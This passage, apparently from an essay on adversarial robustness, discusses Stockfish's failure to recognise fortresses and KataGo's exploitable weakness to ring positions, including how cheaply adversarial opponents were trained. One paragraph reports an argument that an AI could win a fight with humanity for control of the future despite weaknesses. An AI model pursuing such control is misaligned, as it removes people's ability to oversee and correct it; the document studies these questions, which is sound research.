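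Stockfish evaluates this position as clearly winning for White. White still has the extra pieces however far Stockfish searches, so it detects the draw only when its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions, even though its evaluation comes from self-play.

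A commenter on the post explains why Stockfish's developers have not fixed the problem. They accept a change only if it passes a test in which versions of the engine play each other. Fortresses are rare, so code for detecting them has not strengthened the engine enough to justify the added complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. That version would suit somebody who wanted to rely on the engine's evaluation of every position better than somebody who wanted to win ordinary games.

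Go programs have other blind spots, and KataGo's developers have fixed several by hand. Programs often misjudge ladders, so KataGo has a separate routine that calculates them. KataGo also receives a count of each group's liberties, because other programs sometimes failed to notice that they could capture a large group. Neither measure prevented the failures with rings.

Wang and colleagues also built a position that Black can always win by following a simple rule. Black has several separate columns of stones. If White plays between two of them, Black immediately joins those two; otherwise, Black joins any two. Once all the columns are joined, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40 per cent of the time, probably because a single missed reply ruins the plan. The position would almost never arise in a real game, so it shows a weakness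 in KataGo but gives an opponent no practical way to beat it.

### How much these failures matter

A defender of the original claim can argue that the weakness was hard to find. The adversary that used rings played about a million training games and needed roughly 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The attackers also had unlimited practice against a program that never learned from its losses, whereas a human champion who lost a ring this way would be unlikely to lose another the next day.

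But that work is needed only once, because others can then learn the method from a few game records. Some weaknesses also take much less effort to find. Finding the passing trick took about 0.13 per cent of the effort used to train KataGo, though the trick worked only against KataGo with little or no search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches, without training an opponent, for situations in which an agent fails.

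Another reply is that a player can be dominant without being perfect. Stockfish beats every human despite its trouble with fortresses, and a human opponent would have to survive long enough to reach one to exploit that weakness. The post about Stockfish extends this to AI in general, arguing that a system could win a fight with humanity for control of the future even if people were still better at some tasks.

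This is convincing for fortresses, which are rare and usually lose the stronger side only half a point. It is less convincing for rings, because an opponent can repeatedly steer KataGo into them and win the whole game. A weakness matters only if the weaker side can find it, trigger it and use it to win. Go players can lose thousands of games while they look for one, which may not be possible in a conflict outside a game. So neither the failures in Go nor Stockfish's success shows whether humans would find a weakness in time.

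A forecast that KataGo will win now has to specify the opponent. KataGo will almost certainly beat a professional who plays ordinary Go, but it will probably lose to an expert who has learned to exploit its weakness in positions with rings of stones. In 2022 hardly any human had learned to do this, so a forecaster could predict a win without specifying the opponent and still be right. That prediction became less reliable after Wang and colleagues published their games, although the network had not changed.

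Tseng and colleagues suggest quantifying the condition by the computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. Against the May 2024 version of KataGo, an opponent trained with 9 per cent as much computing power won more than half its games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The 9 per cent is an upper limit, because somebody may find an attack that needs less.
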